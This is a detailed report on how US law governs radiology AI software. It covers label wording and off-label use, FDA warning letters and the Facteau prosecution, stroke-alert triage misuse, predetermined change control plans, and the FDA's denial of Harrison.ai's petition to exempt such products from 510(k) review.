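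The indications end with a warning against making patient management decisions "solely on the basis of analysis by MammoScreen". A clinic would clearly go against this if it recalled every woman with a score of 10 before a physician had looked at the images. Sending home every woman with a score of 1 without reading her mammogram would also go against it, because deciding not to recall someone is a management decision too. But because of the word "solely", a radiologist who has read the mammogram, is unsure and recalls the woman because the score is 8 has followed the instruction, even if the radiologist would not have recalled her without the score.

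This sentence is also the only warning in the public summary. The special controls require the labelling to cover, where applicable, situations in which the device may fail or perform worse, so the manual should include any such situations.

### What the performance summary adds

Therapixel ran two crossover reader studies, each with an enriched set of 240 cases. In the two-dimensional study, the average AUC of 14 readers rose from 0.77 to 0.80 with the software. In the three-dimensional study, the average for 20 readers rose from 0.79 to 0.83.

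The two-dimensional study used the original MammoScreen. For version 2.0, Therapixel showed that the new software alone was non-inferior to the old on two-dimensional images, meaning that it was not worse by more than an accepted margin, which the summary does not give. Such a test is a reasonable way to support an update, but the 0.80 comes from radiologists using the original version, not the one the hospital would be buying.

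On three-dimensional images, the software alone had an AUC of 0.84, slightly higher than the 0.83 for radiologists using it. Regardless of the AUC, the clearance does not cover letting the software read mammograms alone, even at a hospital short of radiologists. One stated aim of the studies was to test whether the software alone was non-inferior to radiologists using it, but the summary does not include the result.

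The summary also omits confidence intervals, sensitivity, specificity and subgroup results. The public record for a later version is more detailed. Innolitics' *MammoScreen® (3)* describes standalone testing on 7,544 examinations from 4,429 patients at three US centres, with confidence intervals for some of the results.

### Common uses, inside and outside the label

The table applies the same approach to seven common uses. The second column gives the answer for imaging AI in general, and "depends" means the answer depends on the specific product's label. These answers are based only on label wording and don't cover the legal consequences of using a product outside its label.

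The MammoScreen studies provide no support for skipping low-scoring cases, which is probably the most tempting of the seven because it would save the most time. According to Innolitics' overview of the original version, radiologists in their second session spent only about 2% less time on low-scoring mammograms with the software, so they were evidently still reading them.

| Use | In general | Deciding words | MammoScreen 2.0 |
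|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before the software runs | Inside | "Second reader" requires it; "concurrent" allows it | Inside |
| Viewing marks during reading | Depends | "Concurrent" allows it; "only after the initial read is completed" rules it out | Inside: "concurrent reading aid" |
| Skipping cases scored low | Outside | CADe: "not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist"; CADt: "does not remove cases from a reading queue" | Outside: not "a replacement for the review of a physician" |
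| Use by a non-radiologist | Depends | The intended user, such as "radiologist", "physician" or "dentist" | Inside only for "physicians qualified to read screening mammograms" |
| Use in children | Depends | "Adults" or a minimum age rules it out | Outside: "women undergoing screening mammography" |
| Use on an unlisted scanner | Outside, unless the label defines compatibility by a specification that the scanner meets | "Compatible", read together with the list or specification in the manual | Outside if the manual's description of "compatible mammography systems" does not cover it |
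| Using a triage flag as a diagnosis | Outside | CADt: "aid in prioritization and triage"; the standard of care "remains the default option for all cases" | Does not arise: the indications include no triage function |

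## Use and promotion outside the label

MammoScreen 2.0 is indicated only for screening mammograms. A clinic that runs it on a diagnostic mammogram is using it outside its indications but does not normally break federal device law. If Therapixel advertised the unchanged software for diagnostic mammograms, the company could be selling an illegal device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act regulates what companies put on the market, and Congress left decisions about individual patients largely to clinicians.

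### How the FDA judges a maker's intentions

When the FDA reviews a 510(k), it takes the intended use from the labelling the maker proposes. Once the device is on sale, the agency can consider much more evidence. 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Advertising, a salesperson's remarks, the product's design and the way the company distributes it can all be evidence of that intent.

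The imaginary pneumothorax triage product may send alerts but may not mark a location. Printing "for triage only" on every page of the company's website would not help much if its sales staff showed radiologists a hidden setting that outlines the trapped air, because both the setting and the demonstration are evidence of how the company intends the product to be used.

When the FDA last revised this regulation, some commenters wanted the agency to rely only or mainly on promotional claims. The agency refused, according to the Federal Register (2021), and quoted a dissent in which four Supreme Court justices observed that the Act uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case had left the question open.

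Under the revised regulation, a firm's device does not acquire a new intended use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that clinicians use it in that way. If a company learns from its own usage data that stroke teams act on alerts without waiting for a radiologist, that knowledge alone does not put it in breach. But if it then trains new customers to do the same, the FDA could treat the training as further evidence of a new intended use.

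A new use becomes a legal problem for the maker when it is a "major change or modification" in intended use. Under the rules described in *United States v. Facteau* (2023), a decision by the First Circuit federal appeals court, the company must then submit a new 510(k) at least 90 days before marketing the device for that use, with data on how the use might affect safety and effectiveness. If it does not, the device is *misbranded* because the FDA never received the required notice. It is also *adulterated* because a device without clearance for its intended use falls back into Class III, where it needs a PMA. Neither term implies a fault in the product, so even very accurate software can be adulterated.

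### A chest CT viewer sold as a "Virtual Resident"

The clearest radiology example is AlphaPoint, made by the California company RADLogics. The FDA cleared it in 2012 for viewing and analysing chest CT scans. It could outline structures and report density values that help distinguish air from bone, for instance. Under its indications, it was "not intended to be the primary interpretation".

The FDA's *Warning Letter RadLogics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 515599* (2018) describes much bolder marketing. On its website, the company presented the software as a "Virtual Resident" that detected lung nodules, pneumothorax and fluid around the lungs, and had its findings ready before the radiologist sat down. The company said the radiologist could then concentrate on diagnosis "instead of spending the majority of your time on detection and characterization". A YouTube video showed the words "Additional Nodule!"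 and gave reading times of 12 minutes 30 seconds without the software and 9 minutes 30 seconds with it.

RADLogics was promoting something close to a first reader, which went far beyond image processing. The FDA called it computer-aided detection (CADe) and objected that the company had provided no evidence for it, so nobody knew how often the software missed nodules or marked false ones. The agency considered the risks to patients greater because the marketing encouraged physicians to review only the software's findings.

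Two years earlier, in an April 2016 call with the FDA, RADLogics had agreed that it needed a new 510(k), and it then took the material down. It later restored the website, updated the video and issued a press release comparing the product to a medical resident.

The company's chief executive gave a milder account in AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter*, saying that the website had shown cleared and uncleared products together, with a notice about the uncleared ones, and that the company had since revised the site. AuntMinnie's *RadLogics resolves FDA warning letter* reports that the FDA eventually found that the company appeared to have addressed the violations. In September 2020, RADLogics announced a 510(k) clearance for software that prioritises chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax, according to Imaging Technology News (2020).

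A hospital that bought AlphaPoint based on the website would have had a clearance letter but no evidence for the function it was paying for. It could have found the mismatch by comparing the advertisement with the indications for use.

### Exer Labs and the limits of an exemption

A company can also exceed the limits of an exemption from 510(k) review. Exer Labs listed its Exer Scan as "measuring exercise equipment," a category that includes devices for measuring how far a patient recovering from an injury can move a joint. Such devices need no 510(k) as long as they stay within the limits of the exemption.

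After an inspection in October 2024, the FDA issued *Warning Letter Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218* (2025), dated 10 February. The letter quoted website claims such as "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK [musculoskeletal] Disorders" and an offer to screen patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. The FDA reasoned that measuring a movement is different from using that measurement to diagnose a disease. The diagnostic claims created a new intended use, so the exemption no longer applied and the product was adulterated and misbranded. The same distinction applies in radiology between software that measures a pneumothorax and software that detects one.

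The inspector also found that Exer Labs had no procedures for design controls, complaints, staff training or several other parts of manufacturing quality. These gaps were a separate ground for calling the device adulterated. The lack of a complaints procedure matters to buyers because a company without one is unlikely to notice a pattern of errors.

Later in 2025, the FDA made a similar allegation against the maker of SeniorLife.AI, an app that relied on the same exemption. According to Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025), the company marketed the app to screen for and "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's disease.

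Such letters seem to be rare. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one sent in April 2026 was the fourth to mention artificial intelligence. That count probably misses some relevant cases, since the AlphaPoint letter uses the term "machine learning" and never "artificial intelligence". Even so, the FDA lists more than 1,600 AI devices, so a hospital should not assume that the agency has checked a vendor's website.

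### From warning letter to prosecution

In a warning letter, the FDA asks the company to stop and to explain how it will correct the violations. If the company does not, the FDA can seek seizure of the product, an injunction or civil penalties. Executives can also face criminal charges, and the *Facteau* case shows how little the government has to prove.

In 2006 the device company Acclarent obtained clearance for Stratus, a small perforated balloon, to hold a sinus open after surgery and moisten it with saline. But the company had designed the pores for a thick steroid, and saline ran straight out. In 2007 the FDA told Acclarent that it needed a new 510(k) to market the balloon for use with other substances. One clinical study of Stratus with the steroid stopped when the FDA found that the study posed a significant risk to participants, and another stopped after reports of adverse events.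 Acclarent sold Stratus for use with the steroid anyway. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Acclarent trained surgeons using either the steroid or coffee creamer, which looks similar.

A jury convicted the former chief executive and the former head of sales of ten misdemeanours each, and the court fined them $1 million and $500,000 respectively. According to *United States v. Facteau* (2023), a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the defendants, the jury also found that neither had made false or misleading statements or intended to defraud anyone. They could still be convicted because the misdemeanour requires no intent to mislead.

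The two men argued that the First Amendment protected their statements about the product. The First Circuit disagreed, holding that prosecutors may use speech as evidence of intent. Tyler, in *U.S. v. Facteau*, notes that the verdict followed a string of government losses over more than fifteen years, so the law on truthful promotion is less settled than this case suggests. But an imaging company would be unwise to assume that it can advertise an uncleared detection function just because the function works.

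Companies may still share some information about unapproved uses, and the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) sets out how. If a company follows these recommendations, the agency does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use, according to RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications*. Under these recommendations, a maker of triage software could presumably send a hospital a sound study of the software's diagnostic accuracy, but a sales representative who brought the same study and suggested skipping unflagged scans would take a much greater risk.

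### What the law protects for clinicians

*Practice of medicine* (21 U.S.C. § 396, 2024) bars the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act from interfering with a practitioner's authority to order or use "any legally marketed device" for a patient with any condition. The First Circuit reads this to mean that once a device has 510(k) clearance for one intended use, medical professionals may lawfully put it to other uses. A radiologist may therefore run MammoScreen 2.0 off-label on a man's mammogram.

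The protection applies only if the practitioner has a legitimate relationship with the patient and the device is legally on the market. The FDA can still restrict how a device is sold, distributed or labelled, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses remains in force. The protection limits only the federal Act, so a state medical board can discipline a doctor for a reckless off-label use, and a patient can sue for negligence.

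The D.C. Circuit (2021) applied section 396 to an FDA rule that banned electrical stimulation devices only for treating aggressive or self-injurious behaviour. A majority held that banning a device for one purpose regulated the practice of medicine, and struck down the rule. Congress amended the FDA's power to ban devices in December 2022, so the decision is no longer a reliable guide to that power.

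### When the hospital makes the decision

Section 396 is written for a practitioner treating a patient, so it fits poorly with decisions that a hospital makes for all its patients. The FDA's 2021 rule defines healthcare providers as individuals whom a state has authorised to use medical products, which excludes hospitals. Suppose a hospital decides that radiologists will not read overnight chest X-rays unless the triage software has flagged them. If the on-call doctor can override this policy for a particular patient, the hospital can at least argue that a practitioner is still deciding, but that argument is very weak if nobody looks at the X-ray.

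The hospital has not necessarily broken the Act, because the offences in *Facteau* concern putting an adulterated or misbranded device into commerce, and this hospital is only using one. The vendor may face more legal risk. If its engineers configure the worklist to hide unflagged X-rays, they have done much more than learn about an off-label use.

A hospital that changes an alert threshold may be altering the device. A hospital that picks a setting from the range in the manual is using the product as labelled, but going outside that range is riskier. In a 2011 rule on software that stores and transfers data from medical devices, the FDA said that users who modify such software beyond the maker's specifications become manufacturers themselves. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, argues that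 the same reasoning applies to other medical software. The argument is plausible, but it relies on analogy.

Whatever its legal status, a new threshold can make the published accuracy figures useless. A hospital that raises the threshold to reduce false alerts will miss more disease.

If the hospital builds its own model, section 396 offers no obvious protection, since the model is not a legally marketed device. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices "solely for use in their practice" are separately exempt from registration. FDA guidance on mobile medical apps extends the same idea to a doctor who shares an app with colleagues in a group practice, but not to one who promotes it to doctors generally.

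A radiologist who writes a nodule detector for her own patients is probably within that exemption. According to Health Law Advisor, a hospital that hires data scientists to build the detector and only asks radiologists for advice probably is not. Many states do not allow corporations to practise medicine, and state medical boards are not equipped to review software, so state oversight would not fill the gap if the FDA did not regulate this software. The FDA has treated hospitals as manufacturers before, when they began cleaning and reusing single-use devices to save money, and Congress confirmed the agency's authority in 2002.

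### Stroke alerts mistaken for diagnoses

The FDA has publicly warned about one kind of off-label use in radiology. It involves triage software, such as ContaCT, that alerts the stroke team to a suspected large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage in one of the brain's large arteries. Doctors can sometimes remove the clot if they act quickly. On 11 April 2022, the agency published a letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, because information from real-world use suggested that providers "may not be aware of the intended use of these devices". The FDA warned that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death.

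The letter gives no cases or numbers and does not identify the source of this information, so readers cannot tell how common the misuse was. The American College of Radiology (2023) explains how it could happen. Alerts often reach the treating doctors on a phone app from the same manufacturer, with little or no warning that they are for triage only, and the doctors may then act before a radiologist has checked the scan. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the neuroradiologist Vivek Bansal adds that tracing small, branching arteries through a stack of images is slow, and particularly hard on a smartphone in a bright room. The treating team also has an obvious reason to trust the alert, because the patient is losing brain cells by the minute.

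Trusting the absence of an alert is more dangerous. The FDA stressed that the software cannot rule out a large vessel occlusion, partly because a product may not be designed or tested to check every artery. An unflagged scan means only that the software did not report a blockage in the arteries it checks.

In its letter, the FDA told providers never to use the software in place of an imaging physician's interpretation, and reminded them that unflagged scans stay in the queue for a normal reading. It advised them to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer which arteries their product covers. It also said the software can improve workflow when used as intended. The letter placed no requirements on hospitals, though the FDA said it was working with manufacturers to inform users.

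On 26 July 2023 the FDA updated the letter without changing its recommendations. It added a study that had appeared online that May, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2024). The FDA had funded the study, and some FDA researchers took part. The researchers compared the software's results with the original radiology reports for consecutive "code stroke" CT angiograms, which show the arteries, from two stroke centres using different products.

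In the table, ICA is the internal carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. M1 is the first stretch of the middle cerebral artery, and M2 refers to the branches it divides into.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity reported by the maker | 97% | 87.8% |
| Specificity reported by the maker | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| Scans studied | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no software result | 79 | 20 |
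| Sensitivity, ICA and M1 | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity, ICA and M1 | 91.9% | 97.9% |
| Sensitivity, adding M2 | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Sensitivity, all proximal vessels | 59.9% | 59.4% |

On the largest arteries, the software did slightly better than its maker's figures at hospital B and clearly worse at hospital A. Sensitivity fell at both hospitals as Kunst and colleagues included more vessels in the analysis. When they included all the proximal vessels, the software failed to flag about 40% of blockages. A doctor who took an unflagged scan as normal would have missed those blockages too, unless someone read the images.

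Much of this shortfall may come from arteries the products were never meant to check, so it does not prove that the software is defective. It is a reason to read the labels, but they were not very clear. The maker of hospital A's software reported its 97% for the ICA and the middle cerebral artery, which a doctor could easily take to include the M2 branches. The maker of hospital B's software did not specify the vessels. Hospital A's software also returned no result for 11% of scans, and a stroke team waiting for an alert might not be able to tell a failed analysis from one that found nothing.

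The study probably overstates the software's accuracy because it used the original report as the standard of truth, so a blockage that both the radiologist and the software missed would have counted as a correct negative. The study measured the software's accuracy and not the doctors' behaviour, so it shows that relying on an unflagged scan is dangerous but not how often doctors do so.

Sriwastwa, Aziz and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Performance of Automated Algorithm in Large and Medium Vessel Occlusion Detection*, that an algorithm detected large blockages at the front of the brain accurately but did worse with those at the back and in medium-sized vessels.

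### Whether off-label freedom helps patients

The case for allowing off-label use is that labels lag behind medicine. A maker has to pay for new evidence each time it wants to add a use, and it may never recover the cost if the use is for a small group of patients. If a fracture detector's label covers only patients aged 18 and over, a radiologist might reasonably want to use it for a 17-year-old whose bones have finished growing. Clinicians who try such uses can also discover which ones deserve a proper study. The FDA accepts part of this argument. Its guidance on communications recognises that clinicians may want scientific information on unapproved uses when deciding how to treat patients, according to McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products*.

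The argument against off-label use is that an assistive tool can become a diagnostic one without anyone testing it for diagnosis. The maker doesn't have to apply for a new clearance if hospitals adopt the new use on their own, and it has less reason to pay for a study if hospitals are already buying the product.

The freedom to use products off-label also works best when clinicians can see whether a new use is helping, and with imaging software they often cannot. In its petition to loosen 510(k) review, Harrison.ai argued that radiologists would readily detect changes in the software's performance by looking at the images. The FDA rejected this argument, Carey reports, noting that a physician looking at a screening mammogram cannot definitively tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy, and that the answer may become clear only after a misdiagnosis. Kunst and colleagues had to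 review 1,346 examinations, artery by artery, to find gaps that doctors at the two hospitals could not have measured from their own cases.

The argument for allowing use outside the label is therefore much stronger when the software adds to a full reading than when it replaces one. A radiologist who uses the fracture detector on the 17-year-old still examines the whole X-ray, although a wrong mark could sway her. A stroke team that sends a patient home because no alert arrived is relying on the software to rule out a blockage, which the FDA has said it cannot do.

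## How a cleared product may change or gain functions

When a company changes its cleared software, it is the first to decide whether the existing clearance still covers the new version. Under 21 CFR 807.81, which FindLaw reproduces, the company needs a new 510(k) if it plans a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change in the device's intended use. If the company concludes that a change meets neither condition, it documents the change in its quality records and releases the update.

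The rule applies to improvements as well as to changes that might do harm. In slides explaining the rule, FDA lists changes made "with intent to significantly affect safety or effectiveness" among its guiding principles. Retraining a model to find more cancers is one such change.

The agency advises companies on such decisions in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The trade magazine MPO reproduces two of the questions from the draft. One is whether the change creates or requires a new control for a risk of significant harm. The other is whether it could significantly affect performance directly tied to the intended use.

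### Three changes to one product

Suppose a company has clearance for a second reader that marks lung nodules on adults' chest X-rays. The label lists X-ray machines from two manufacturers. The company can correct a typo in a menu without a new 510(k), but it is also planning three larger changes.

Suppose the company retrains the network on 50,000 more X-rays, and sensitivity rises from 80% to 86%. On a test set with 100 nodules, the new version might find 12 that the old one missed and miss six that the old one found. If radiologists also tend to overlook those six, the update could make the software less useful to them in some cases, despite the better average. The company therefore needs a new 510(k), unless the FDA has authorised the change in advance. If retraining made almost no difference, the company might reasonably decide not to submit, but it would have to test the new version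 to find out.

A company may want to add a third manufacturer's X-ray machine to its product's label. The network stays the same, but the new machine may produce sharper edges or stronger contrast, and the software may then mark more blood vessels or miss more nodules. The FDA treats a new make or model of imaging machine as a change that can require a new submission. But if the label defines compatibility by a technical specification and the machine meets it, the existing clearance arguably covers that machine already.

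Suppose a company wants to change its software from a second reader to a concurrent reader, so that radiologists see its marks from the start. The change might take a few lines of code and would not affect the software's standalone accuracy. But the company would almost certainly need a new 510(k), probably with a new reader study, because it tested the software only on radiologists who had finished their own search first. The intended use is probably the same, since the FDA has cleared both kinds of reader under one regulation, but the indications would change if they include the words "second reader".

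The change that needs the least programming may therefore need the most new evidence.

### Permission in advance

A company that significantly improves its model twice a year would need a new 510(k) each time. In December 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

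FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have the same three parts as in the December 2024 version, which explains them in detail. The table applies them to the nodule product.

| Part | What it should cover | What the company might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether it is automatic, and whether every site gets the same version | Retrain up to twice a year; add X-ray machines that meet a stated specification; give every hospital the same version |
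| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests with pass marks set in advance, and the release of updates | Test on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data; release only if sensitivity rises and false marks do not |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will control the risks | Retraining could improve results for large nodules at the expense of small ones, so test small ones separately |

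The company has to follow the protocol closely. If it promised to confirm every nodule in the test set with a CT scan, but relied on a panel of radiologists because it could not find enough scans, it would probably need a new 510(k), even if the new version performed better. In a similar example from the FDA, a maker of ventilator software has to make a new submission because it used a different reference standard from the one in its plan. A company that releases an update that does not follow its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device.

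A PCCP can cover improvements in performance, new sources of the same kind of image, and some changes in use, such as tuning the software for a group of patients already within the indications. By law, the changes must stay within the intended use. The FDA believes they should generally stay within the indications too, because it is hard to judge in advance whether software will be safe and effective for a new one. The agency may make an exception for a limited change, such as naming another device the software can work with.

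One of the FDA's examples is triage software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The maker's plan allows retraining the model for higher sensitivity and extending it to more X-ray machines, so the maker makes both changes without a new submission. The maker then uses the same images to train the model to identify pneumothorax. Although the new function is as sensitive and specific as the old one, it still needs a new submission because pneumothorax was not in the plan.

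None of the agency's examples involves a change in reading order. A PCCP seems a poor way to turn the nodule product into a concurrent reader, because the change would probably alter its indications and the company would have to show how radiologists behave when the marks are visible from the start.

A competitor that cites the nodule product as its predicate must compare its own software with the version the FDA cleared, without the changes made under the plan. The competitor therefore cannot claim equivalence to a version that no reviewer has examined, but it may only have to match an older and weaker one. The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later 510(k).

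The FDA will also consider plans for software that updates itself or adapts to each hospital. Two hospitals using the same product could then see different marks on identical X-rays, so users particularly need to know what has changed.

### What users must be told

The FDA recommends that the labelling disclose that the device uses machine learning and has a PCCP, and warn that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the data supporting it, the software's current performance and how the company will inform users, for example through a version history or revised instructions. The public summary should cover the planned changes, the tests and the performance the software must reach before the company releases an update.

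These are recommendations, but the law allows the FDA to require labelling about changes as a condition of a particular plan. The agency can also require the company to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a nodule product's regulation number exactly what the maker has to disclose about updates.

The FDA now requires much of this disclosure for one device type. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), published on 17 June, added 21 CFR 892.2055. The regulation covers software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images and has a PCCP as part of its design. This device type began with a De Novo request from Caption Health for software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping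 chamber pushes out with each beat. The FDA granted the request on 24 February 2023, eight weeks after Congress created PCCPs.

The special controls require the maker to document the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and the risks. The label must state that the device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), describe the changes made so far and the evidence for them, and include a version history. It must also explain how the maker will make future changes and inform users.

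The FDA treats misunderstanding of an update as a risk in itself. Suppose an update allows the software to accept a view of the heart that it used to reject. A clinician who doesn't know about the change may assume the software still rejects that view and not check which images it used.

Under 21 CFR 892.2055, the label must also give test results with confidence intervals. This regulation covers only measurement software, and new products of this type still need a 510(k). A computer-aided detection (CADe) product can also have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but its own regulation does not include the update rules in 892.2055.

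### Harrison.ai's petition

A PCCP helps a company improve a product's existing functions. Harrison.ai, an Australian radiology AI company, wanted an easier way to add new ones, so on 22 October 2025 it petitioned the FDA to exempt some CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt products from 510(k) review.

FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), the notice that invited public comments, sets out the terms. To sell a new CADt product without review, a company would need at least one earlier CADt clearance. For a new product of any of the other three types, an earlier clearance for any one of those three would be enough. A company with clearance for software that marks tooth decay on dental X-rays could therefore have started selling software that grades breast lesions on MRI without showing the FDA any evidence for the new product.

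The company would still have to meet the existing special controls, including those on testing, and the products would remain in Class II. *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* stresses that the usual rules on complaints, adverse events and recalls would also apply. The company offered new controls, which the American College of Radiology (2026) summarised in its comments. Makers would have to monitor performance after launch, let users export the AI results and put the instructions for use inside the software. They could supply the product only to sites that had a training programme for it and qualified users who could interpret the images without the software.

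By law, the FDA can exempt a Class II device if it determines that a 510(k) is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. It generally considers four factors:

1. The device has no significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks.
2. The characteristics it needs to work safely and effectively are well established.
3. Users can readily detect changes that affect safety or effectiveness before they cause harm, or such changes would not materially increase the risk.
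4. Changes are unlikely to move the device into another class.

The law would have treated the petition as granted if the FDA had not responded within 180 days of receiving it.

### The case for the exemption

Harrison.ai mainly argued that American patients were missing out on software already in use elsewhere. Its paper *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and estimates that AI assists with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country. It describes systems that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, while the company's own nine FDA clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans.

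The effort needed to gather evidence could explain part of this difference. Suppose a company wanted to test software for 100 findings in a reader study, with 100 positive X-rays for each finding. If every X-ray had only one finding, the study would need 10,000 positive X-rays. If 15 radiologists read each one with and without the software, they would do 300,000 readings, not counting any normal X-rays. A real study could need far fewer readings by using X-rays with several findings, but the burden would still be heavy. The petition argued that an exemption would let companies choose other methods, including studies of many findings together.

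Other vendors supported the petition, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Quibim blamed the current system for a market of products that each look for a single finding, although it wanted safeguards such as mandatory transparency and user training. The system does allow some broader tools, and the FDA has cleared triage software for nine findings on abdominal CT. Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) process for "every minor software update or new lesion type" added little safety for experienced manufacturers. This argument is more convincing for minor updates, many of which need no 510(k) or could go into a PCCP, than for new lesion types, which add a function nobody has reviewed.

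Lunit also liked that the exemption would keep out "unproven manufacturers". This would certainly reduce competition for companies that already had clearances, but it would protect patients only if one earlier clearance were good evidence that a company's next product works.

### The objections

Carey reports that most of the more than 45 comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA (2026), argued that success with one product does not guarantee success with another, because performance depends on the training data, the patients, the type of image and the workflow. A company that has built a good mammography tool may have no experience with brain scans. RSNA also pointed out that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as updates, including products built on new kinds of AI.

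The American College of Radiology relayed its members' concerns about the petition and made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it, but neither endorsed the petition nor asked the FDA to reject it. One concern was that a company might obtain clearance for a simple product just to qualify for the exemption, then use the exemption for a much riskier product. The College therefore suggested requiring the earlier clearance to be for the same device type and in a relevant clinical area. Experience with chest X-rays, for example, would not qualify a company to skip review of software for chest CT.

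Several objections concerned what would happen after launch. RSNA warned that radiology AI can miss something without any obvious malfunction. The College noted that a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the report, without notifying the FDA's adverse event database. The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, argued in *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) that voluntary reporting and a shortage of good studies often make it impossible to know whether a device has a significant history of problems. This makes the first exemption factor hard to apply, especially as the FDA declined in 2020 to require routine postmarket data for CADe.

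The College's members also worried that hospitals would have to do checks that the FDA no longer did, without being paid for them. A large hospital might manage, but a small practice would mostly have to trust the vendor. Buyers would also lose the public 510(k) summary, so the College wanted a public model card in its place. It also recommended requiring participation in a national registry that compares performance across sites. The College had an interest in this recommendation because it runs such a registry, which it offered as an example, but a registry could reveal a decline in performance that individual hospitals would miss.

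The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging called the proposal "a dangerous gamble with patient lives", Radiology Business reports. The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, said the existing system successfully filters out poor algorithms. The AI vendor RevealDx also wanted the FDA to reject the petition entirely. It had received an FDA clearance that same month, so it might have qualified for the exemption itself.

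RSNA favoured PCCPs, but wanted the FDA to strengthen them and make them mandatory. It proposed letting radiologists and hospitals, as well as vendors, report departures from expected performance directly to the FDA and ask for changes to a plan. It also wanted long-term access to earlier software versions, to help hospitals work out whether an update had caused a new pattern of errors.

### Why the FDA refused

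The FDA denied the petition in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the 180 days ran out. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the FDA could not legally grant it.

One reason was that detection and diagnosis need different tests, as Carey explains. A study of whether clinicians find more abnormalities does not test how well software scores a lesion the user has already selected. The accuracy of QuantX, for example, depended partly on where the radiologist clicked, a problem that a company experienced with CADe might not think to look for. The FDA added that expertise in collecting suitable cases, or in establishing which patients have the disease, may not transfer from one use to another even within the same type.

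The agency's point that radiologists often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one also counted against the petition. A gradual decline in the software's performance is even harder to notice. If a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, 50 of whom have cancer, a drop in the software's sensitivity from 90% to 85% would mean two or three more missed cancers a year, too few for the clinic to distinguish from chance. The third exemption factor depends on users noticing such a change before it causes harm.

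The FDA also did not accept the proposed monitoring plans as a substitute for review. Each manufacturer would have assessed the risk of its own device and decided what monitoring matched that risk, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate individual plans.

The FDA's most striking evidence was that it had put every 510(k) under one CAD product code on hold, including those from companies that already had an authorised CAD product. Carey reports that performance testing was among the reasons for every hold, while Harrison.ai says in its reply that this was true in "most cases".

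All of these products eventually received clearance, so the holds do not show that they were unsafe. Some companies may have needed to run better tests, while others may only have needed to explain the tests they had done. Harrison.ai argues that a hold rate of 100% is a reason to re-examine the FDA's expectations. That is fair, because a standard that every applicant initially fails may be unclear or unreasonable. But the hold rate also weakens the petition, which relied on experienced companies to choose adequate tests without review. If even they cannot predict what the FDA will accept, an earlier clearance is weak evidence that they will choose well on their own.

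### Harrison.ai's reply

The FDA suggested that companies use PCCPs to achieve some of the petition's aims and discuss their plans with the agency before submitting them. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's reply, says that PCCPs, as the FDA now administers them, do not solve the main problem, the evidence required for software that looks for many findings. The feeding tube example supports this complaint, because a company cannot use a plan for one finding to add another finding later, even if the software detects both equally well.

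The company now wants the FDA to change its evidence rules and endorses three proposals from the public comments. Under these proposals, the FDA would accept standalone tests instead of reader studies as the main evidence, make more use of clinical data from other countries, and count time savings as a clinical benefit alongside accuracy.

The proposal on foreign data is the easiest to defend, if the patients and scanners resemble those in the United States. Relying mainly on standalone tests is harder to justify for a second reader, because the tool's benefit depends on how radiologists respond to its marks. Harrison.ai argues that clinicians routinely verify the software's recommendations, and the American College of Radiology was open to a similar change if makers supplied exempted products only to users who could interpret the images without them. But experiments on automation bias suggest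 that even such users often follow wrong advice.

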